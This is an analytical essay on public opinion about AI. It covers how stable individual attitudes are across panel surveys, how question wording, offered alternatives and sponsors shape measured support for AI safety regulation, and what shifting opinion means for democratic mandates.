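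Seventy per cent may sound like a mostly settled public, but coin-tossing alone would produce 50%. In this example, the share with firm views is:

firm share = 2 × share who repeat their answer − 1 = 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40

Converse found that about 65% of people took the same side both times. By the same formula, that would mean only 30% had firm views.

Two interviews can't show whether people are tossing coins, because the same figures would appear if nobody guessed and each person had a 30% chance of sincerely changing their mind during the year. A third interview a year later can separate these explanations. If 60% toss coins, 70% of people will give matching answers in the first and third rounds, because each toss is independent of the earlier ones. If people sincerely change their minds, only 58% will match, made up of those who keep their view both times (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) and those who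 change it and then change back (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%).

### When real views look unstable

Measurement error can make a stable opinion look unstable. Someone may misread a question, click the wrong box or hesitate between "agree" and "strongly agree". When answers are on a scale, researchers usually measure stability by the correlation between rounds. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answer doesn't help predict the second.

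Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people rather than errors like these. If it is the same in both rounds and the errors are unrelated, then:

observed correlation = true stability × reliability

With an observed correlation of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.75, true stability is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8.

Whether to trust this correction depends partly on what counts as an error. Freeder and colleagues point out that averaging several questions reduces random noise from any source, not only from bad questions. The correction can therefore also remove the sincere wavering that Zaller and Feldman described, as if it were error. If it does, the corrected 0.8 is a guide to people's long-run leanings, and the raw 0.6 is a better guide to how they will answer next time.

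### Panels on attitudes to AI

Several teams have questioned the same people about AI more than once, but not every survey called "longitudinal" does this. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) uses the word for a survey that excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier round, which makes it a repeated cross-section.

In the United States, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues followed up participants in Bingaman and colleagues' framing experiment and repeated its three questions on support for AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). In Finland, Bergdahl, Latikka and colleagues used twelve positive and eight negative statements about AI (*Self-determination and attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, 2023). Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues asked Dutch people how ChatGPT would affect society (*The next media-fueled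 moral technology panic*, 2025).

*Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) describes data from a panel study by a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. The study followed Americans, most of whom already used AI. A much smaller study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), tracked both people's attitudes and how dependent on AI they felt.

| Panel | Rounds | People in first and last round | Average change |
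|---|---|---|---|
| Brewer and colleagues | 2, March to autumn 2020 | 1,936 and 1,205 (62%) | Support up from 2.57 to 2.66 (scale 0–4) |
| Bergdahl and colleagues | 2, spring 2021 to spring 2022 | 1,226 and 828 (68%) | Positive views 4.20 to 4.15, negative views 3.80 to 3.74 (scale 1–7) |
| Dubèl and colleagues | 5, with views on ChatGPT from early to autumn 2023 | 2,216 and 1,128 (51%) | Expected effect on society slightly smaller and slightly better |
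| Henestrosa | 6, September 2024 to July 2025 | 1,007 and 514 (51%) | Fewer saw AI as a social actor, and intention to use it fell |
| *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* | 3, over more than a year | 114 in the analysis | Positive views 3.84 to 3.65, negative views 3.45 to 3.17 (scale 1–5) |

The averages moved little in most of these studies.

### How much individuals moved

Chance could explain both of the small changes in Finland, but individual Finns' views changed much more than the averages did. Bergdahl and colleagues do not report the correlation between rounds, but their table gives within-person standard deviations of 0.43 points for positive views and 0.50 for negative ones. These appear to measure how far each score lies from the person's own average. With two rounds, that distance is half the change between them, so the changes had standard deviations of about 0.86 and 1.0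 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a quarter of people changed by more than one point in their positive views, and about a third in their negative views.

These figures also allow an estimate of the missing correlation. For positive views, where scores had a standard deviation of 1.15 in both rounds:

correlation = 1 − 0.86² / (2 × 1.15²) = 0.72

The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.66 for negative views. Both figures depend on that reading of the table. If 0.43 and 0.50 were instead the standard deviations of the changes, the correlations would be above 0.9, which is too high given the scales' reliability of about 0.92 for positive views and 0.88 for negative ones. Correcting for that reliability gives a true stability over the year of roughly 0.78 for positive views and 0.75 for negative ones.

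Finns who came to feel freer in how they used new technology, or closer to other people through it, also became more positive and less negative about AI. Bergdahl and colleagues write that these feelings changed their attitudes. But people reported both in the same questionnaire, and warming to AI may make someone feel more comfortable with technology in general.

*A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2025) measured attitudes in Finland between 2021 and 2024 to 12 uses of AI, including medicine, defence, recruitment and political decision-making. When people felt more connected to others through technology, they again tended to view AI more favourably. A greater sense of freedom was linked to attitudes for only some uses, which suggests that attitudes to AI in medicine and in defence don't always change together.

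The abstract reports 1,226 participants and 4,904 observations, exactly four per person, but no average changes or correlations between rounds. Bergdahl and colleagues' panel also began with 1,226 Finns in 2021 and had lost about a third of them a year later. If this is the same panel, the 4,904 observations must include rounds that people missed or answers that the researchers filled in, so the total doesn't show that everyone stayed.

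The American panel from 2020 gives a less precise estimate of stability. Each extra point of support for AI in March predicted 0.48 points more support in the autumn (0.42 in standard-deviation units), after Brewer and colleagues controlled for 16 other traits and habits. The plain correlation is probably higher, because traits such as education went with support for AI in both rounds. But it can't be much above 0.70, since earlier support and all the other traits together explained only 48.5% of the variation in later support, and √0.485 = 0.70. Correcting for a reliability of about 0.79 puts true stability over six months between 0.53 and 0.88.

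The average in that panel rose by only 0.09 points, but people's answers moved somewhat further apart, with the standard deviation growing from 0.91 to 1.05.

### News, science fiction and conversation

Brewer and colleagues wanted to know what changed people's views of AI. In the first round, they asked people what the words "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. About 13% mentioned a danger, such as machines taking over, surveillance or lost jobs. Another 11% mentioned science fiction, and 9% mentioned progress.

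People who followed technology news nearly every day became about 0.3 points more supportive of AI than those who seldom did. The researchers attribute this to the tone of the coverage, since 55% of news stories about AI in those months presented it as progress and 33% as a danger. That is plausible, but people who were already becoming interested in AI may also have read more about it.

Neither watching science fiction nor talking about technology had a clear effect on its own. But frequent conversation about technology was associated with a more negative change in attitudes among keen viewers of science fiction, and a more positive change among people who followed technology news closely. These combinations explained less than 1% of the variation in later attitudes, so they are a minor influence at most.

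Dubèl and colleagues found that news had less influence. They matched 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT to the outlets each person read. People who saw more coverage heard of ChatGPT sooner, but the tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether they thought it would make society better or worse. The two results may differ because the American study covered technology news in general, while the Dutch one estimated exposure to particular articles. Both relied on people's own reports of what they read, which are often inaccurate.

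The Dutch team had expected to see the start of a moral panic, a burst of public alarm about a new technology. Instead, views of ChatGPT became slightly more positive over 2023, while concern about AI jumped in American polls. The two findings can both be right, since concern about AI in daily life covers far more than one chatbot. The Dutch team also first asked about ChatGPT in January and February 2023, after its release, so some of the initial shock may already have passed.

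The Dutch researchers removed anyone who said they had heard of ChatGPT and later said they hadn't, because some people may have learned that answering "no" let them skip questions. This was sensible, but it also removed some of the most careless respondents, so the remaining answers are probably steadier than the public's.

### Who stays in a panel

The Tübingen study shows how dropout can look like a change in behaviour. The share of participants who used AI rose from 76% to 89% over six rounds, or from about 766 users and 241 non-users to about 459 users and 55 non-users. The same rise would appear if nobody changed their habits but 60% of users and 23% of non-users stayed in the study. Some people probably did start using AI during that year, but the totals can't show how many. According to Henestrosa's notes, non-users who did not intend to start were also excluded, which would raise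 the share of users.

Sources differ on how many people took part in the last round. Henestrosa gives 514, but Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* gives 434, perhaps because of stricter exclusions. Ehrhardt examines whether finding AI useful or creepy in one round predicts trust in the next, but the conference abstract contains no results. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* lists several analyses as still in progress.

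In *From Tools to Companions*, Luther and Sarigül expected people to increasingly see chatbots as social actors, but participants increasingly described them as tools. Participants' intention to use AI started high and declined, apart from a small rise towards the end. The abstract doesn't give the size of these changes or a correlation between rounds.

Cheng and colleagues found the opposite trend in Americans' metaphors for AI, which became more humanlike between May 2023 and August 2024. The Tübingen study began the following month, so the trend may have reversed, but the studies' different methods seem at least as likely to explain the results. Cheng and colleagues asked new people each month for their own metaphor, while the Tübingen team asked the same people, most of them users, to classify an AI they knew. People who use a chatbot every week may come to see it as a tool, even as new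 users arrive who think of it as a friend.

The fall in intention to use AI may also be partly due to how the team chose its sample. A group recruited because they use AI, or plan to, will include some people who are unusually keen when they join. Their later answers will tend to fall back towards their normal level even if nothing about AI has changed.

Among the 114 people in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, positive and negative attitudes toward AI both declined. A single question that asked people to choose between hope and fear might not have shown this, because the two changes would largely cancel out. Participants may have come to see AI as more ordinary, or they may have tired of the questionnaire and agreed less strongly with everything. The sample is too small to support many conclusions about the public.

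A larger panel could show whether the rise in concern after ChatGPT came from individuals who changed their minds. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) reports three survey rounds with 8,806 people in six European countries. That is exactly the size of the six-country sample that Bergdahl and colleagues questioned in October and November 2022, so the panel's first round probably took place just before ChatGPT's release. The result announced so far is a lasting difference between people, with those who had more trust in political institutions, especially the European Union, being more positive about AI. Attitudes that rest partly on trust in institutions may be slow to change, but the abstract does not report how far they moved.

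### Stability compared with other issues

For comparison, in Freeder and colleagues' American and British panels that asked four questions on economic policy, the average correlation between rounds was 0.45 for a single question and 0.62 for all four combined. Party loyalty in American panels typically has a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85, even though it is measured with only one question.

At first sight, the Finnish estimates of 0.72 and 0.66 make attitudes to AI look steadier than views on economic policy. But the Finnish scales had twelve and eight questions, and errors cancel out better in a longer scale. A standard rule, the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts the reliability of a scale of k similar questions from the reliability r of one:

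reliability of k questions = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A reliability of 0.92 for twelve questions implies about 0.49 for one question and 0.79 for four. If true stability is 0.78, a four-question version of the Finnish scale would have had a correlation of about 0.78 × 0.79 = 0.62, the same as the average for economic policy. A single question would have had a correlation of about 0.38, slightly below the 0.45 for economic policy.

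The Finnish panel also covered only a year, while most of Freeder and colleagues' panels covered three to five. Over three to five years, attitudes to AI would probably look less stable than views on economic policy. This comparison is rough because it treats all the questions on a scale as interchangeable and uses a correlation estimated from a single Finnish panel.

In Dubèl and colleagues' model of the Dutch data, a person's previous answer about the size of ChatGPT's effect on society predicted their next answer with a standardized coefficient of 0.51. That is close to the yardstick for a single question, but the survey rounds were only about two to four months apart. The model also included other influences, so the coefficient is not a simple correlation.

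### Views on safety policy

None of these panels measured whether people's views on AI safety policy stayed the same. Brewer and colleagues came closest by asking about public funding and a ban, but they combined the answers with general support for AI into one score. A person can like AI and still want mandatory testing, so their view on the rules could change even if their attitude to the technology doesn't. Battiston and colleagues asked some participants about government intervention a second time, but the published comparison was between groups that had heard different speeches, so it doesn't show how many individuals changed their answer.

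Freeder and colleagues found that people give much steadier answers when they know where the parties or candidates stand. The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if they knew the parties' positions on it. In the countries that Battiston and colleagues studied, leading politicians had hardly mentioned AI by 2024, so most voters had little chance to learn the parties' positions. This is a reason to expect unstable answers on safety policy.

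However, even people who didn't know the parties' positions gave moderately steady answers on abortion and on busing children to desegregate schools. People may find it just as easy to form a view on protecting children from chatbots. Views on safety policy could become steadier if parties took clear, opposing sides, although some of that steadiness would come from voters adopting their party's position.

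## How the wording of a poll changes measured support for safety policy

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% within a single questionnaire, given to 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. The institute, which argues for stronger AI rules, concludes that a majority wants binding oversight under every wording it tried. The table gives selected results, in per cent, from the full questionnaire in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

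| Format | Question | For the first option | Against, or for the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | 86 | 6 | 9 |
| Agree or disagree | Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | 84 | 7 | 10 |
| Forced choice | Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Forced choice | Mandatory guardrails or a temporary ban | 66 | 21 | 13 |
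| Forced choice | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63 | 17 | 19 |
| Forced choice | Required or voluntary government review | 65 | 22 | 14 |
| Support or oppose, after arguments | Safety tests by companies before release | 71 | 13 | 16 |
| Support or oppose, after arguments | Government tests for national security risks | 59 | 23 | 18 |
| Support or oppose, after arguments | Shared international safety standards | 55 | 26 | 19 |

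The report mentions split-sample experiments, but the questionnaire doesn't mark any policy question as shown to only some respondents, though it marks other questions that way. Apparently everyone answered every version. If so, the policy questions were not a split-sample experiment, and people who had just backed one form of oversight may have backed the next to be consistent.

The questions also describe different policies. Few people would object to an off switch whatever the question format, so the table can't show how much of the gap between 86% and 59% comes from wording.

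### How the alternative changes support for a ban

Mandatory standards, or guardrails, were more popular than either a ban or no regulation, but support for the ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. Under the ban, systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research proved them safe. About 63% chose it over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over guardrails. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. They may have been consistent, because anyone who ranks guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last would answer this way.

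When a poll asks only about a ban, people have to imagine the alternative, and many probably imagine that nothing will be done. The Sentience Institute's 2023 survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) asked about proposals one at a time. In that survey, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, the same share that chose a ban over no regulation in 2026. Support was 64% for a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems, 69% for a six-month pause, and 71% for regulation to slow development.

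Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, call slowing AI a softer form of regulation and banning it a stronger one. In the AIMS data, people who saw more risk or trusted government more tended to favour both. Support fell by only eight points from the mildest proposal to the most drastic. Many respondents may have been expressing a general wish for caution rather than judging each measure.

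Support for banning local data centres also depended on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% preferred a ban to data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% preferred it to data centres with guardrails. It also reported that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails, which overstates support because the only other option in that question was a data centre without guardrails. When people could refuse a data centre, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the one with guardrails.

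### Agreeing with a statement or choosing between two

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, a habit known as acquiescence. The AIMS survey gives a rough measure of it. When asked whether they supported regulation to slow AI, 71% of people agreed, and when asked whether they opposed it, 37% agreed. These figures add up to 108%, which would be impossible if everyone had one view and reported it.

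Suppose that acquiescence added the same amount, x, to both figures and that everyone really was either for or against:

2x = 71 + 37 − 100 = 8, so x = 4

True support would then be 67% rather than 71%. If 15% of people had no real view, x would be 11.5 and true support just under 60%. Either way, a majority favoured a slowdown, but that majority may have been much smaller than the headline figure.

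A forced choice avoids this problem because both options give people a statement to agree with. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for mandatory review before release barely changed with the question format. It was 65% when people read arguments for and against a formal review, 65% when the alternative was voluntary review, and 68% when the alternative was "light-touch oversight". The last question also compared the review to the one for new drugs, which might have raised support slightly.

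A forced choice gave a very different result on cooperation with other countries. In the AI Policy Institute's question, 49% of Republicans supported shared safety standards and 33% opposed them. But when Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether to coordinate with other countries or act independently, six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently and six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate. The gap between the parties was six points in the first poll and roughly twenty in the second. People can support common standards and still put national independence first, though the Fox News question may also have covered more than safety.

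### Whether the question names a cost

The AI Policy Institute says in its report that its central questions paired regulation with the counterargument, but the question that produced the largest majority, 78%, did not. People choosing between guardrails and no regulation read that guardrails would help stop AI from being used to make bioweapons and from "evading human control", but read nothing about expense, delay or lost innovation. The 78% therefore measures support for protection with no stated drawbacks.

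Other questions did include objections. 71% of people favoured mandatory safety tests by companies even after reading that opponents thought this would "slow innovation and give the government too much control". Only 59% favoured government testing for national security risks after reading similar objections. Government experts would do that testing, which may have put off people who distrust the government.

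Support can stay high even when the question mentions a drawback. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Gallup also found that Americans preferred safety rules even if they meant slower development. But most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and for them a slowdown is hardly a drawback. A harder test would mention higher prices, a delayed medical treatment or China taking the lead in AI. When the AI Policy Institute's question on international standards included opponents' warning that China would carry on without restrictions, support was only 55%.

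The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in summer 2025. Many were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals before Congress, apparently because they thought the benefits outweighed that risk.

In spring 2023, YouGov tested three wordings of a question about pausing some AI research and found 58% to 61% in favour. One version, which included a short statement of opposition, got 60%. In April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities then asked 2,444 American adults a more neutral question. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause and that other leaders disagreed. One of YouGov's versions had said that more than 1,000 had signed. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour and 25% opposed.

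Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording explains the lower figure. The answer options may have mattered too, since 20% of its respondents chose a neutral answer. Among people who took a side, 67% favoured a pause, compared with 74% for YouGov's version with the opposing statement. The remaining seven-point gap could come from the wording, the samples or the two or three weeks between the polls.

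### Whether people can say they are not sure

Polls without a "not sure" option produce larger majorities. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of adults support making companies publish the results of safety tests. Respondents had four options, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and the four percentages add up to 100. To compare such a poll with one that lets people say they are unsure, we can look only at those who took a side:

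support among people with a view = support / (support + opposition)

Counting only respondents who took a side, support for mandatory safety tests in the AI Policy Institute's poll is 71 / (71 + 13) = 85%. This removes most of the apparent 18-point gap between the two polls, even though only one of them presented arguments against the policy.

A missing "uncertain" option can also create a false trend. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were uncertain. In September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC found 64% saying "too fast", but the poll's three answers add up to 99%, so almost no one was recorded as uncertain. Excluding uncertain respondents raises the 2023 figure to 60%, so the real rise may have been only about four points rather than 15.

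### What people think "AI" means

How a pollster defines AI can affect people's answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of its respondents expected more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. It suspects that Monmouth's description made people imagine a hostile machine. But Rethink Priorities also let people choose from more degrees of good and harm, which may have drawn them away from the middle answer. Only 19% of its respondents expected equal good and harm, compared with 46% of Monmouth's.

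In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults using a longer definition of AI, which mentioned self-driving cars and music recommendations but also described some AI as able to work "without human supervision" and replace people in many tasks. Respondents were then asked about AI in science and technology: 69.5% agreed that it would have harmful unintended consequences, and 51.7% that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% must have agreed with both. A pollster who asked only one of these questions could report that the public was worried or hopeful, depending on which one they chose.

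When a poll doesn't define its terms, people supply their own definitions. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, asked 500 American adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, then used an AI interviewer to find out what they had in mind when they answered. Among people who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits. Among the 36% of respondents who had also considered effects on society, 31% did.

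Second Raven says that these thoughts entirely determined the answers, but it did not assign the thoughts at random. Sceptics may be more likely to mention job losses when asked to explain their view. A better test would ask a random half of respondents about AI in their own lives and the other half about AI in society.

### Who should regulate

The industry group TechNet, which describes its members as "innovation economy CEOs and senior executives", opposes separate AI rules in each state, though not all regulation. TechNet (2025) announced in June that 76% of voters wanted a single national policy "after hearing about options". The wording of a similar TechNet poll of 1,978 registered voters in November, the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), shows what voters in these polls hear.

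TechNet's poll asked voters to choose between a single national policy and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". It offered no option for both, neither or no opinion, and 71% chose the national policy. Voters then answered twelve more questions, most of which linked state laws to problems such as a Chinese lead or struggling start-ups. When TechNet repeated the original question, 75% chose a national policy. The one-sided questions had little effect, perhaps because voters had answered three questions about foreign competition before the first choice.

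In the same month, a YouGov survey seemed to find the opposite. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*, 57% opposed a provision to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence", 19% supported it and 24% were unsure. The institute opposes such a provision, and its wording was also slanted. "Block" sounds harsh, and the question mentioned that Congress would add the provision to a military spending bill, so some people may have opposed the provision because they disliked the bill.

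These results are compatible, because people can want the federal government to lead without wanting to bar states from regulating. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked who should take the lead, 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states, and 33% were not sure. Among those who chose, 78% picked the federal government, close to TechNet's result. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, half of voters would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, another 20% would let them set their own rules, and only 16% would bar them from regulating. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 73% want both levels of government to regulate AI, an option TechNet's poll did not offer.

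Pollsters can also tell people which party backs a proposal. Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group that favours regulation, told Democratic voters that the bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from "Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress". It then asked whether Democratic leaders should support the bill. The answers partly reflect what Democrats think of Trump.

### Sponsors and samples

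Poll sponsors choose both the questions and how to describe the answers, and their descriptions can be inaccurate. TechNet's summary says that 68% think state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI, but the question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect a local government to set. Similarly, a heading in the AI Policy Institute's report says that every oversight measure it tested got more than 65% support from Republicans, but government-led safety standards got 61% and shared international standards got 49%.

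The AI Policy Institute's respondents came from online panels that people sign up to join. Weighting made the sample match the electorate on age, gender, race, education and past vote, but it can't correct for other differences between people who join such panels and those who don't. The 4.2-point margin of error doesn't include error from those differences. In 2023, the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar answers. This is somewhat reassuring about the institute's panel supplier, but YouGov's respondents also sign up, and repeating the same questions can't show whether their wording is slanted.

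The institute's results by age differ from those of other surveys, which is a reason for caution. Only 41% of its voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center found in the same month that adults under 30 were more concerned than those aged 50 to 64, and both Annenberg and Eom and colleagues also found younger adults more negative. Likely voters may differ from other adults, but another possible explanation is that some of the young respondents clicked at random. If a quarter of them did so on a question with three answers, 86% support would fall to about 73%, close to the 74% of under-35s who supported an off switch. Random answers would make the institute's majorities look smaller than they are, so they can't explain the high support.

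*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports similar public support for control over AI in an Associated Press–NORC poll of a randomly recruited panel. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. People can call everything important, so the gap between these two answers is more informative than either figure alone.

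Measured support can also depend on the sample, even when the wording hardly changes. In January 2023, Monmouth found that 55% favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Rethink Priorities asked nearly the same question in April and found 70% in favour. The release of GPT-4 in March may have changed some minds, but Rethink Priorities also recruited its respondents from an online platform whose users may be unusual. An earlier Harris–MITRE poll found that 82% supported government regulation of AI, a vaguer proposal that was easier to agree with.

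### Two ways to ask about extinction

A September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, and only 4% chose AI. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and an asteroid impact also ranked above AI. The table shows these results alongside answers to other questions.

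| Question about AI | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that it could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| Concerned that it will end the human race | AIMS, 2023 | 52% |
| Agree that it is likely to cause extinction | AIMS, 2023 | 48% |
| Concerned that it might end the human race | YouGov, spring 2023 | 46% |
| Very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, no date given | YouGov, spring 2023 | 44% |
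| Likely to cause extinction | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| At least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| At least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| The likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

The highest and lowest figures are consistent. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 15% chance has good reason to be concerned about AI, but would name nuclear war as the more likely cause of extinction. If everyone reasoned this way, all respondents would express concern about AI on the first question, and none would name it as the most likely cause on the last.

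Most of the 69-point difference comes from the difference in questions rather than the years between the polls. In spring 2023, 46% of respondents said they were concerned when YouGov asked about concern, while 4% chose AI when Rethink Priorities asked about the likeliest cause, a gap of 42 points. The other 27 points reflect changes in opinion as well as differences between Quinnipiac's poll and YouGov's. Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival, which is easier to be concerned about than the end of the human race.

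The passage of time probably explains fewer than 20 of those points. When YouGov repeated its question about the end of humanity, it found a 19-point rise among liberals but none among conservatives, so the national rise was probably well below 19 points. Repeating Rethink Priorities' question today would show whether more people now consider AI the most likely cause, which the questions about concern don't measure.

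Concern in a poll can also be weaker than it sounds. Rethink Priorities found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. The 73% who were concerned in Quinnipiac's poll include 35% who were only "somewhat" concerned. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

### Which findings survive rewording

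Majority support for mandatory safety rules is the most robust of these findings. It holds when the alternative is voluntary review, when people read objections, when they can say they are unsure, and when they can say there is too much regulation. Annenberg, which uses a randomly recruited panel, found in June and July 2026 that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Even among Republicans, 58% said too little.

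The size of the majority is much less certain. Support ranges from just over half to nearly nine in ten depending on the rule and the wording, so a single figure such as 78% or 89% is weak evidence of how many people would still support a particular law. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 76% would make companies prove their systems safe before release, but the question left out what counts as proof and what happens to a useful product that can't pass.

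Support for a ban on more powerful AI falls when people can choose a milder safeguard. The preference for federal leadership persists when the wording changes, but it does not extend to taking powers away from states. Republican support for international cooperation is even weaker, and turned into opposition when the alternative was to act independently.

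## What shifting opinion means for democratic support of safety policy

People who agree that most Americans want safety rules for AI, but that few treat it as a top issue, still disagree about what legislators should do. Some regard majority support as a mandate. Others expect that support to shrink once rules have visible costs or well-funded opponents. Advocates of deliberation want citizens to study and discuss AI before their opinions guide policy. Some see sudden public alarm as a chance to legislate, though the resulting laws may be hasty or short-lived.

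### Three things people call volatility

People often call opinion volatile when national averages move, when individuals switch sides, or when answers depend on the wording of the question. Each of these causes different problems for a legislator.

Average opinion can shift while a bill is being passed, which can take two years, or before it comes into force, which can take longer. Its sponsor therefore needs to know whether the majority will last. The record on AI is fairly reassuring, since public concern jumped in 2023 and had not fallen by 2026.

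When individual voters change their minds, it affects elections even if average support stays the same. Suppose 70% of voters support a testing law in two successive years, but after the first year a fifth of the supporters (14% of all voters) stop supporting it and an equal number of other voters start. Only 56% of voters supported the law in both years. A representative who voted for it in the first year may face some disappointed voters in the second, although the polls look the same. The 56% depends on the assumed rate of switching, and the true figure could be well above or below it.

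Because poll results depend on wording, legislators drafting a bill would learn more from a poll that describes the actual bill, its costs and the most likely alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, but a legislator who relied on that figure would lose support once an opponent proposed guardrails. Waiting for opinion to settle would not help, because even people with steady views would switch to the milder option.

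### Majorities as a mandate

Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, argues that Congress would find common ground more often if the public had more influence. The program's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports surveys of more than 40,000 Americans before the midterm elections. Majorities of both parties in every competitive state and district surveyed supported the same 82 policies, which covered AI and thirteen other topics.

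Kull's strongest evidence on AI comes from surveys in which people hear the other side before they decide. The Program for Public Consultation (2024) gave respondents a briefing and strongly worded arguments for and against each proposal, after experts on both sides had reviewed the text, and did so again in 2025. The table gives the results from *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). The first three proposals concern AI that makes important decisions about people, such as those in banking or healthcare.

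| Proposal | Support in 2024 | Support in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government test before the AI goes into use | 81% | 79% |
| Government audits of AI already in use | 77% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government on request | 72% | 74% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% |
| Labels on all publicly shared deepfakes | 83% | 80% |
| Treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% |

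If both surveys had a margin of error of about three points, chance could explain any change of up to roughly four points. Only support for the weapons treaty fell by more than that.

In 2025, between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against regulating decision-making AI convincing. Since 79% still wanted a government test, at least 38% (59 + 79 − 100) supported the test even though they found an argument against it convincing. Most polls can't show whether people keep their view after weighing an objection, as this group did.

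The project's count of 82 policies is weaker evidence. The researchers chose policies that had already won support from both parties in earlier surveys, so the count can't show how often the parties agree in general.

Briefing respondents also frames the issue. For *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that AI programs can increasingly find their own solutions to complex problems and communicate in human-like ways, and compared the proposed approach to the testing of new drugs. This comparison probably raised support a little, but a similar one made little difference in the AI Policy Institute's poll, so it is unlikely to explain the 79% majority.

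The Maryland surveys used panels that anyone can join, but a nationally representative survey of 1,330 citizens found similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in February and March 2026, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Among people who expected AI to be very bad for the country, 83% said too little, as did 43% of those who expected it to be very good. Support for regulation would therefore probably fall, but not disappear, if the public became more positive about AI.

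Defenders of the mandate can also point to the Senate, which in 2025 voted 99–1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. ExpertFile's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* observes that the vote matched majority opinion, whatever the senators' motives were. Those motives must have included more than public opinion, which was much less lopsided than the vote. In Common Sense Media's poll, 59% of voters opposed the provision, and Republicans opposed it by only 50% to 31%.

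Perhaps the best objection is that support for "regulating AI" doesn't show much about who people want to write the rules or what they want in them. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 poll in which 82% of American voters said technology executives could not be trusted to regulate themselves. In another survey that year, 63% of Americans thought government regulators understood new technologies too poorly to regulate them well. A legislator could reply that voters rarely settle such details on any subject. If most people want safety tests after hearing the arguments against them, there is a good democratic case for requiring some tests and using hearings to decide which.

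### Support that costs nothing to express

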